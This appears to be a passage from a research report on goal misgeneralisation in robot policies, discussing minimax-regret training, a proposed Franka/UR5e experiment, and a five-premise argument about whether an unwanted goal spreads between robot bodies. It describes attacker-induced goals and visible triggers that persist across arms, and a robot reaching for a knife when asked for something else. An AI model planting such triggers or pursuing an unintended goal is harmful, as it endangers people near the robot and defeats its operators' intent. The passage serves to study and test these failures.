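Later experiments reproduced the problem in simpler environments. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents that train with the goal always in the top right corner of a grid and misgeneralise when the goal moves. One of the policies is a decision tree, which makes the fault easier to spot because people can read its rules.

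*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training can leave such a goal in place. Suppose an agent scores 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise, and the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. Always running to the end lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.001, so training that only nearly maximises the average may never correct it. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. It is 1 in the unusual level, so a method that minimises the worst regret gives the mistake full weight even though the level is rare. In grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust to goal misgeneralisation, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

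Some robot policies show a similar failure when they keep fetching the ketchup after someone asks for the milk, but the experiments that found this didn't test whether the wrong goal carries over from one body to another. No published experiment seems to have tested this, though there has been little systematic search for such cases.

The experiment would train one policy on a Franka and a UR5e. The cup would always be the leftmost object in the Franka's data, so "fetch the cup" and "fetch the leftmost object" would look the same in training. The UR5e would practise grasping various objects one at a time, but never the cup. It would then be asked for the cup, with a cup on its right and a sponge on its left. For comparison, a second policy would be trained on the same data, except with the Franka's cup in varied positions. If the UR5e takes the sponge only under the first policy, that policy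 has learned the wrong rule from the Franka's data. Moving both objects while keeping the cup on the right would show whether the policy learned to fetch the leftmost object or to make a fixed movement to the left.

### From shared goals to shared misalignment

The argument that one robot's unwanted goal will spread to another has five premises:

1. *The policy pursues an unwanted goal while it controls the first robot.* TRAP and TRACO show that attackers can bring this about, at least for short tasks such as picking up the wrong object.
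2. *The policy represents this goal in the same way for the second robot.* None of the attacks tests this. With an entangled code, the same activity could represent a different goal on the second robot.
3. *Whatever activates the goal on the first robot also activates it on the second.* INFUSE suggests that a visible object can remain a trigger after a change of arm. A particular starting posture is less likely to.
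4. *The activated goal controls what the second robot does.* An instruction or a habit specific to that robot could override it, and InstructVLA shows that even the attacker's text may not be enough.
5. *The second robot has the skills to achieve the goal.*

Together, these premises imply that the second robot can also bring about the unwanted outcome. If any premise is false, the goal may not spread in this way, but both robots could still misbehave. They could receive the same text from a planner, see the same misleading patch, or separately learn the same wrong goal from the same coincidence in their training data.

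The most common objection is that a policy may lack the skill to pursue the same goal on a different robot. It may have learned the goal of getting a knife on one arm, but might be unable to pick one up with another. Ye and colleagues note that, even on a single robot, their attack depends on whether the policy can still guide the arm through the target task from wherever the attack has taken it. There is also little evidence for very different bodies. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that nearly all tests of networks designed around the shape of the body took place in simulation.

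However, many unwanted goals require no special skill. A robot that can hand someone an apple can probably hand them a knife. Skills can also transfer between robots. Ai and colleagues showed that π0.7 could fold shirts on UR5e arms without any folding data from those arms. A wrong goal could therefore transfer to another robot along with the skill needed to achieve it.

Lack of skill also affects a robot's success more than its choice of goal. If the second arm keeps reaching for the knife but drops it, a test that counts only completed tasks will miss the unwanted goal. The robot may still hurt someone in the attempt, and ordinary training on cutlery could later teach it to grasp the knife. Researchers should therefore record which object the arm reaches for as well as whether it succeeds, and repeat the test whenever the robot learns new skills.
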